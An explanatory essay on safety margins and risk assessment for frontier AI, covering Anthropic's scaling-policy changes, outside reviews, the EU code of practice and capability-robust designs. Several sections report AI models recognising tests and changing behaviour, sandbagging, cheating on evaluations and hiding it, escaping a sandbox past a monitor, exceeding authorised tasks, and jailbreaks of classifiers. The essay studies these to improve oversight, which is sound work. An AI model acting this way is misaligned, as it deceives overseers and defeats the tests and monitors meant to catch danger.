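Every developer can make the same argument. In the example, each of the five could say that stopping alone would barely reduce the total risk, so all five could continue even though a joint pause would remove it. Anthropic tries to limit this with promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or until it loses the lead. If all its serious competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, neither promise requires a delay, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider one.

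*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The earlier promise was therefore weaker than many readers thought, but it still mattered because the company would have had to break it or publicly change it before continuing.

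### From a buffer to a safety case

The changes of 2024 and 2026 moved Anthropic from a safety margin towards comprehensive risk assessment. In 2023 staff compared a test result with a trigger, and the policy set the response. Now staff assemble the evidence on each threat and estimate the total risk, and the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether it is acceptable. The company has kept some margins, including a commitment to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Unlike reactor assessments, the new assessments rate risks in words such as "low" and "very low" rather than giving probabilities.

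The most developed part of the risk reports resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Their advantage for AI is that they can cover a whole system, including its monitoring and users, whereas a buffer in effective compute covered only one number.

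The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment that shows up in all situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. Some of the claims back each other up, as barriers do, but others have no backup, including the claim that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. If that analysis has missed an important threat, the other seven claims offer little reassurance. The Reactor Safety Study made the same kind of claim about its list of accidents.

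The claims can also fail together, because a model that recognised tests could conceal both its abilities and its aims. Anthropic's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is a poor independent check on whether Claude can be trusted. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the argument about misalignment is more formal than those about automated research and weapons.

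People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must already be safe. Even a crude pass mark leaves less room for this bias if it is set in advance.

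The 2024 rewrite removed a number that Anthropic could not measure, so little real protection was lost. The 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause, which was a more serious loss because the promise had made it less important to measure the buffer accurately. With the promise in place, a warning shortly before the danger was enough, but now it has to come early enough for the company to finish the safeguards while it continues to train new models.

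In return, outsiders learn far more than they did in 2023, as the disclosure of the classifier gap shows. The public goals have also produced work that Anthropic can be graded on. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in which it grades itself, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways round its classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing the system with the results of its public reward programme.

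*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds the roadmap and risk reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering as much in return. Its overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how competitors respond.

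### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August risk report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the safety case for misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would show if the risk were higher.

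This is a serious criticism of the safety case, even though the reviewers agreed with its conclusion, because a good assessment should produce a different result when the danger is different. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also weakens with every new model, so it cannot replace a safety margin that should hold as models improve.

The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

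METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as low, although its best tests had become too easy to show how much the models were improving.

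In a separate report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If progress was previously ninefold per year, then across METR's range the old sixfold buffer would now last about three to seven and a half months, and the worst-case reserve three to seven weeks.

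Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. It had reason to withhold them because details of how it speeds up research could help its competitors do the same. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so the public knows that evidence is missing but cannot assess it.

### A threshold met on expected progress

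Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The first is that a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI itself, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling researchers' output is not enough, because that does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

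On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

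A threshold that counts expected progress can trigger before the danger arrives, which was one of the main benefits of the old buffer. It may suit a fast-moving technology better, since tests can only measure models that already exist. But the usefulness of an early warning depends on the response to it. The 2023 policy required a pause if a model triggered a test without adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.4, meeting the research threshold leads to work on security, monitoring and alignment, and to an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. This version requires a delay only in the circumstances that depend on competitors.

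Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin training its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and alignment first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. At the doubled rate of progress in the table, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in six weeks, slightly more than the worst-case reserve in the 2023 design.

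Critics object that such a delay depends entirely on Anthropic's judgment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. It adds that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, well before Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

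The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the 2026 rewrite among reasons to doubt Anthropic, because it abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance of safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices such as strict filtering of biological content and a delay in releasing an earlier Mythos model. These are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but weaker evidence that it would pause if that meant a much larger loss, which is the situation a binding promise is for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely.

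### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI took a similar precaution to the one Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4. In July 2025 it applied its stricter biological safeguards when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. Shelving the model was more costly than adding safeguards, but easier to justify, because OpenAI had direct evidence of a problem. If the model had behaved well in the tests and badly elsewhere, OpenAI would probably have released it as planned.

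## The safety margin in the European Union's AI code

OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions under their own policies. In the European Union, both companies also have legal duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models assess the risks in full and then add a safety margin to allow for possible errors in the assessment. The code does not set the size of the margin.

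### The law behind the code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It sets extra duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning their advanced abilities could lead to large-scale harm. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

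The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of values a model learns by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion learned values and 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold.

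The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient but rough proxy for its danger. A company can estimate it before training starts, and the model's behaviour cannot distort it. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the current threshold, using only about 4 × 10²³. Cheaper computing also brings unremarkable models over the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warn of this in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to update the threshold and consider measures of ability too. Companies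 can already argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

Signing the code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text of the code in the unofficial edition by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*.

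The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or later. They did not postpone the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

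The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of them covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

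### Measure 4.1

The margin appears in Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter, as part of a longer process that a developer must complete before releasing a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
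3. Compare the findings with *risk tiers* that the developer has defined. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. Apply a safety margin, and decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
5. If they are not, hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

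The margin must be "appropriate" and take account of uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The source of the risk may change, because a model may gain abilities after its assessment. The assessment may suffer from *under-elicitation*, where testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, and developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Someone may get round, switch off or undermine the safeguards.

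The code therefore requires both a comprehensive risk assessment and a safety margin, much as Benjamin and colleagues recommended for rockets. In the code's recitals, signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that the available science cannot fully assess.

The code requires measurable tiers but not a measurable margin. Developers may express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate", and it is hard to say what a margin below "moderate" would be. They must describe the margin to the AI Office in a report on each model, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. They must also act before a model reaches the unacceptable tier if they can foresee that it will soon do so.

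### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests its model on 100 problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. It decides that, with its present safeguards, the risk would become unacceptable if the model could solve 60 of them, and sets a tier there. It then makes three allowances:

- 9 points for abilities the model may gain before the next full assessment;
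- 12 points for abilities the testers failed to bring out;
- 8 points for safeguards that are weaker than they seem, since a less capable model would then be just as dangerous.

Each allowance covers its type of error 95% of the time. The allowances total 29 points, so on the most cautious reading the developer must act when the model scores 31.

If the errors are independent, however, all three are unlikely to be large at once. Suppose they also follow bell curves centred on zero. The margin that covers the total error 95% of the time is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

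√(9² + 12² + 8²) = √289 = 17

The developer could then wait until the model scored 43. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, the margin becomes √(289 + 552*r*), where *r* is the correlation between each pair of errors, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for perfect correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | Margin needed | Score at which to act | Chance that a 17-point margin is too small |
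|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 43 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 36 | 12% |
| 1 | 29 | 31 | 17% |

A developer that wrongly treated the errors as independent could more than triple its chance of missing the danger. Some correlation is likely in practice. A model that recognised tests could hide its abilities from the testers and make the safeguards look more effective than they are. After a model's release, a new tool could both add to its abilities and help people get round its safeguards.

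The calculation also has weaknesses. Nobody knows whether the errors follow bell curves, and the tails of the distribution matter here, as they do for steel and concrete. The third allowance is little more than a guess, because no experiment has shown how many points on a laboratory test a weak safeguard is equivalent to.

### Abilities gained after testing

People can often improve a finished model's abilities at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for doing this, such as better prompting and access to tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most techniques improved results on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. A single technique equivalent to a twentyfold increase would have exceeded Anthropic's old sixfold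 buffer.

The effect on a test score can be just as large. In 2024 researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface designed for AI agents, and it fixed about 12.5% of the software faults in a standard test. With a simpler set-up that only retrieved relevant files, it had fixed 1.3%. A developer who had tested only the simpler version would have needed a safety margin of about 11 percentage points, or a factor of more than nine. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, remains a key factor in improving models' abilities.

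Forecasts have also often been too low. In 2021, forecasters working with the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from around the start of 2025, the median expert did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test before 2030. Tests that spring showed that a model had already done so.

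These examples are not a random sample, because surprises attract more attention than accurate forecasts. They are still relevant to the code, because developers following it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. A developer that based its margin on a forecast of steady progress would have been caught unprepared in both cases.

### When a model recognises a test

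Even a well-equipped tester may get a misleading result if the model knows it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, for which Anthropic examined its models' internal states. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice or action in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. To set an allowance, a developer needs to know how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour and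 in which direction, but according to the post, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of either.

The direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have made its cheating look about a fifth as common as it was.

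Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that found the opposite. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

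Tests of ability can also err in either direction. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when testers look for dangerous abilities. Models also cheat to raise their scores: AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Cheating may lead a developer to take precautions too early, which mainly harms the developer. The margin has to allow for sandbagging because it may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

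OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the company's test also tended to do better in real use, so testers can still use such a test to compare models. The test is less useful for assigning a risk tier, which depends on the score itself rather than the ranking. If a model deliberately hides an ability, its score may have no fixed relation to what it can do, just as the dose of TGN1412 that monkeys tolerated had no fixed relation to the dose that harmed people. Subtracting 12 points, or even 30, does not solve this problem. Testers need a different kind of evidence, such as results from extra training that draws out hidden abilities.

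### Safeguards that fail later

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though doing so has become harder. The time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still a short time for a determined attacker, and other attackers can reuse a method once someone publishes it.

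A long search that finds no flaw is also limited evidence that none exists. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. When the company invited the public to attack a newer version in February 2025, somebody found one within about a week.

An unchanged safeguard can also weaken as the models it guards against improve. In one AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so roughly one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The test used a pre-release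 version with its protections switched off, and the monitor did not read the model's reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to become harder. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. An allowance for safeguards that was adequate for one model may therefore be too small for the next, even if the developer hasn't changed the safeguards.

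### How signatories handle the margin

The developers' own frameworks contain several kinds of margin, some of which predate the code. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, came close to setting a numerical margin. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and designed "early warning" tests to leave a buffer below each critical level of ability. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Outsiders would need to know how far apart the two levels are, and how quickly models advance from one to the other, to judge how much protection the buffer gives.

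OpenAI describes its "High" and "Critical" levels of ability mainly in words, and acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached one. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that in August 2026 the company slowed work on its Astra model because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic, which has replaced its numerical buffer with written arguments, used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that a model might help novices develop biological weapons. Under such a rule, however, an overconfident developer with poor tests could rule out dangers that a more careful one would not.

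xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numbers. One of its conditions for releasing a system was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. This is a limit and not yet a margin. If the company expects real attackers to succeed twice as often as its testers do, for example, it has to aim for fewer than 1 in 40.

Some companies' policies also allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, on the grounds that their own model would then add little extra risk. Such a clause could remove the safety margin entirely. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and said that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

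### Flexible wording and enforcement

There is a reasonable case for not setting the margin as a number. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and the four compulsory risks have no common unit of measurement. A figure that suited a biology test in 2025 might mean nothing for manipulation, or for a test that most models now pass. Anthropic chose a number and later admitted that it could not tell whether its tests provided the buffer. Developers could also design their tests to leave exactly the gap that a legal figure required. The code instead requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", so the standard should rise as the science improves.

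The opposing case is that a developer can satisfy the wording with almost any margin, because it chooses the test, the tier, the allowances and the argument that they are enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and that decisions such as when to stop testing remain largely hidden from regulators. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, similarly complains that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. NASA's managers were wrong about the safety margin of their O-rings, but because they had stated it as a number, Feynman could show where their reasoning failed. A margin described as "appropriate" gives a critic much less to check.

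The AI Office could meet both concerns by asking each developer to state its own numbers in advance and explain them. Margins could then differ by risk, and each developer would have made a claim that later evidence could contradict. The code already requires "details" of the margins in each model's report. The European Commission has filled in vague wording elsewhere in the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns a commitment about who manages risk into a detailed checklist.

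Developers could base their first figures on their own past errors. Suppose a company has recorded, for each of its last nine models, how many points later techniques or outside testers added to the model's original score. If the company uses the largest of those nine gaps as its allowance, and the next model is comparable, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the next gap will be larger. To bring the chance down to 1 in 20, it needs records for 19 models. Few developers have that many comparable models, and if progress is speeding up, the next gap may well be the largest yet. The method would therefore give a minimum allowance, and the company should add to it to account for the acceleration.

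The AI Office could also check the developer's figures by using its power to test models. In the worked example, the developer allowed 12 points for under-elicitation. If it reported a score of 40 and the Office's testers got 55 from the same model, the 15-point gap would exceed that allowance. One such result might be due to chance, because the allowance was meant to cover only 95% of cases, but several would be strong evidence that the developer's margins were too small. The Office would need testers at least as skilled as the developer's. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, whereas the experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100.

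## AI designs meant to stay safe at any level of capability

The margin in the EU's code and Anthropic's old buffer both depend on estimates of how capable a model is or soon will be. Such estimates have often been too low, and they are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. Some researchers therefore look for designs that would be safe however capable the system turned out to be.

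### The most awkward possibility

In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Anders Sandberg proposes that engineers should design for the most awkward possibility. People testing a new explosive should stand as far away as they can. A cryptographer should assume that the attacker has more computers and more talent. AI safety researchers should not assume that AI will be weak or that its users will be sane.

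The most awkward possibility depends on what the engineer is relying on. A project planner worries that nothing will work, but for safety it is more awkward if AI succeeds dramatically and soon. Sandberg adds that researchers should not count on very capable AI to solve the safety problem, for instance by having one smart system monitor another. They should assume that AI could be capable enough to do harm but still too weak to give them the help they need.

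This kind of caution has little downside in cryptography. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so 20 more bits cancel out a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. An attacker may still get around a longer key by exploiting a flaw in the cipher. Nobody has found an adjustment for AI with so little downside, because restricting what a system can do usually makes it less useful. Sandberg accepts that people can ignore some unlikely dangers, but only if they have good reason to think them unlikely.

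### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, describes three ways in which a design for AI can depend on how capable the AI is.

*Robustness to scaling up* means that a design doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to break it. Suppose developers reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions, so that the best way to get the reward also produces something people want. A more capable AI may find a way round the restrictions and get the reward without producing what people want. Garrabrant suggests checking a design by imagining that the AI maximises its goal completely.

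*Robustness to scaling down* means the design doesn't rely on the AI being very capable. Suppose an AI predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It might be safe if its predictions were perfect, but errors accumulate when predictions build on one another. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, all 100 predictions in a chain are right only 37% of the time. Garrabrant doesn't expect such a design to work with a weak AI, but wants it to fail gracefully.

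A design has *robustness to relative scale* if it doesn't rely on its parts being about equally capable. Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans and another part, the checker, rejects the dangerous ones but misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the first part can search through 1,000 different dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If it can search through 5,000 and the checker hasn't improved, the chance is over 99%.

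In a comment on the post, adamShimi doubts that relative scale matters as much as the other kinds of scale, because developers often train the parts of a system in the same way and can expect them to have similar abilities. Developers can also test whether a part is well above the level it needs. These replies are reasonable where abilities are easy to measure, but they rely on the estimates of ability that the design was supposed to avoid. Garrabrant admits that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to use systems without it and be careful not to push them too far.

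### Safety reserves in machine learning

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh suggested that a model can fail safely by giving no answer when its confidence is low and passing the case to a person. Safety reserves were harder to carry over from engineering, because a model that sorts medical scans has no load or strength.

Their solution was to compare a model's expected harm with that of the best possible model for the same conditions. Designers then look for the worst result across all conditions that might occur. The comparison works like a safety factor when expressed as a ratio, and like a safety margin when expressed as a difference. In this invented example, two models look for tumours in scans.

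| Conditions | Lowest possible error rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Older patients | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| A new scanner | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Largest ratio to the lowest possible rate | | 2.5 | 2 |
| Largest difference from it | | 15 points | 3 points |

A hospital that tested only its usual patients would choose model A, but a hospital that didn't know which conditions it would face should choose model B, whose results are never far from the best possible. Neither hospital needs to know how likely each condition is.

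Researchers have since used similar worst-case methods to certify image classifiers. They can prove, for example, that no pixel change smaller than a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. An attacker who rotates the whole picture may change the pixels by more than that, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

In machine learning, a safety reserve came to mean protection against the worst condition on a list. It helps when designers don't know which of the listed conditions will occur, but not when the one that occurs isn't on the list. This is a serious limit for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list everything people will use it for.

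### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove limits on the harm an AI system can do. They doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways round its safety rules within a day of its release. The proposal has three parts:

1. a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
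2. a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
3. a *verifier*, which produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, engineers can prove only how a system responds to its inputs. They could prove that a robot never exceeds a certain speed, but not that it never runs into anyone.

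Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then one second to brake. The specification is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. If the world model lets people move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the robot must begin stopping when someone comes within 6.5 metres, because it travels 2 metres while stopping and the person can cover 4.5 in that time. This rule doesn't depend on an estimate of how often people run at robots, and it holds however capable the robot's planning software is. But the proof doesn't apply if somebody cycles through the warehouse at 8 metres per second, because the robot would then have to begin stopping at 14 metres.

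Human behaviour is too complex to predict in detail, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a world model that specifies a set of things people might do. The verifier then has to check the AI against all of them. A larger set gives more protection but rules out more of the AI's useful actions.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. At the bottom, the only assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data. Next come simulators whose workings nobody can inspect, then models that a machine learns and people test against accepted science, then models that experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

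Even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to answer many questions. Whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells, and TeGenero's trial went wrong because the people running it lacked such facts. The specification can be just as difficult to write. Engineers routinely write them for automatic controllers, but nobody has a precise definition of "harmful" that would cover all the advice a chatbot might give.

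A proof also doesn't remove the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. To raise it to 99.9% over 10,000 steps, ε must be about 1 in 10 million. As with the collider reports, most of the remaining risk is that one of the argument's assumptions is false.

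Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit, which weakens this last reply. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models that predict people better may be harder for people to understand.

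If the method worked, developers would not need to forecast an AI's abilities or understand its inner workings, but they would need to know more about the world and about what counts as harm. Greater capability would not help an AI fool a sound proof checker, because the checker would reject every invalid proof. But a more capable AI could search more plans and find more that were safe in the world model but harmful in reality, so the world model would have to improve as the AI did.

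So far, engineers have mostly used such proofs for systems whose surroundings they can describe well, such as aircraft controllers and collision-avoiding robots. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to extend these proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early evidence that AI can learn world models with measurable errors, and can use learned models to improve its behaviour with a guarantee of safety.

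Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that a system that predicts accurately can still cause harm through errors in its observations, memory, planning or actions. AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2024, so verification now looks easier than modelling the world or defining harm. No developer appears to have published a verified safety guarantee for a general-purpose model's effects on the world.

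### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, is also trying to build an AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) called this design "Scientist AI", because it would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. In a LawZero overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues attribute agency to intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world. They hope that limiting the goals and the means will let intelligence grow safely.

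Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

1. Software labels the training data. If someone writes that a drug is safe, the system learns that this person said so on a certain date, not that the drug is safe. Only measurements, proofs and similar evidence count as facts. The AI then has to explain why people say things instead of imitating them.
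2. Developers train a *predictor* to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the data. They never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, so training gives it no reason to steer events.
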